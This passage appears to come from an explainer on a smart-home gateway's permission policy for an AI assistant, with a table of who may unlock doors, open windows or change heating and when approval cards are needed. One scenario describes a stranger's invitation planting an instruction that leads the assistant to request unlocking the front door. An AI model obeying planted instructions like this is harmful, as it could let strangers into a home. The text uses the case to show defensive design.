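| Unlock the front door | An adult at any time; the child from three to four on school days | An order or approval from that person's phone, or an adult's button; valid once, for 30 seconds |
| Close the window | Anyone in the house | Nothing more, provided the motor stops when it meets resistance |
| Open the window | An adult | A card naming the window and how far it will open; refused if the house appears empty |
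| Set the heating between 16°C and 21°C | Anyone in the house | Nothing more |
| Set any other temperature, or turn the boiler off | An adult | A card giving the temperature or "off", and for how long; the boiler keeps its own frost protection |
| Change this policy or create a routine | An adult | A card showing the complete rule |

Approving a card requires a fingerprint or PIN, even if the phone is already unlocked. Anyone in the house may give certain commands, but the gateway can't verify who is in the house, so a stranger's invitation could still close the window or change the heating by a few degrees. The adults accept this risk in exchange for fewer prompts.

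On the evening of the stranger's invitation, a card asking to unlock the front door appears while the adult is hearing about tomorrow's meetings. The adult did not ask for this and has good reason to refuse, though some people would approve it out of habit. If the planted instruction instead triggers the request only when the adult asks to unlock the door, the gateway merges the two identical requests and unlocks the door once, as the adult ordered. Unlocking it again would require a new card.

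On Saturday evening the guest asks the assistant to open the window and says the adults have agreed to it. The gateway still sends the adults an approval card. When the guest asks for 20°C, the heating changes without approval. The policy works less well at one in the morning, when the guest comes back from a party and can't get in because the adults are asleep with their phones on silent. The adults could avoid this by lending the guest a key or by giving the guest's phone permission to unlock the front door until Sunday evening. Either would also let the guest bring in anyone else, but the phone permission expires by itself, whereas a key can be copied.

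At 3:20 on a Tuesday afternoon, the child unlocks the door with their own phone and the adults don't receive a card. If school closes at noon because of snow, the gateway refuses the same command and asks an adult, who can approve it from work after phoning to check that the child is at the door. When the child asks the assistant to open the window, the adults get a card. After three refusals, the gateway temporarily stops passing on the agent's requests. The adults can still use the app and the button during that time, so the child can't lock them out by asking repeatedly.

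The child may also pick up an adult's phone and try to approve the card. The fingerprint check stops this unless the child has watched the adult type the PIN. A child who knows the PIN can open the door at any hour, and the log will record the adult as the person who opened it.
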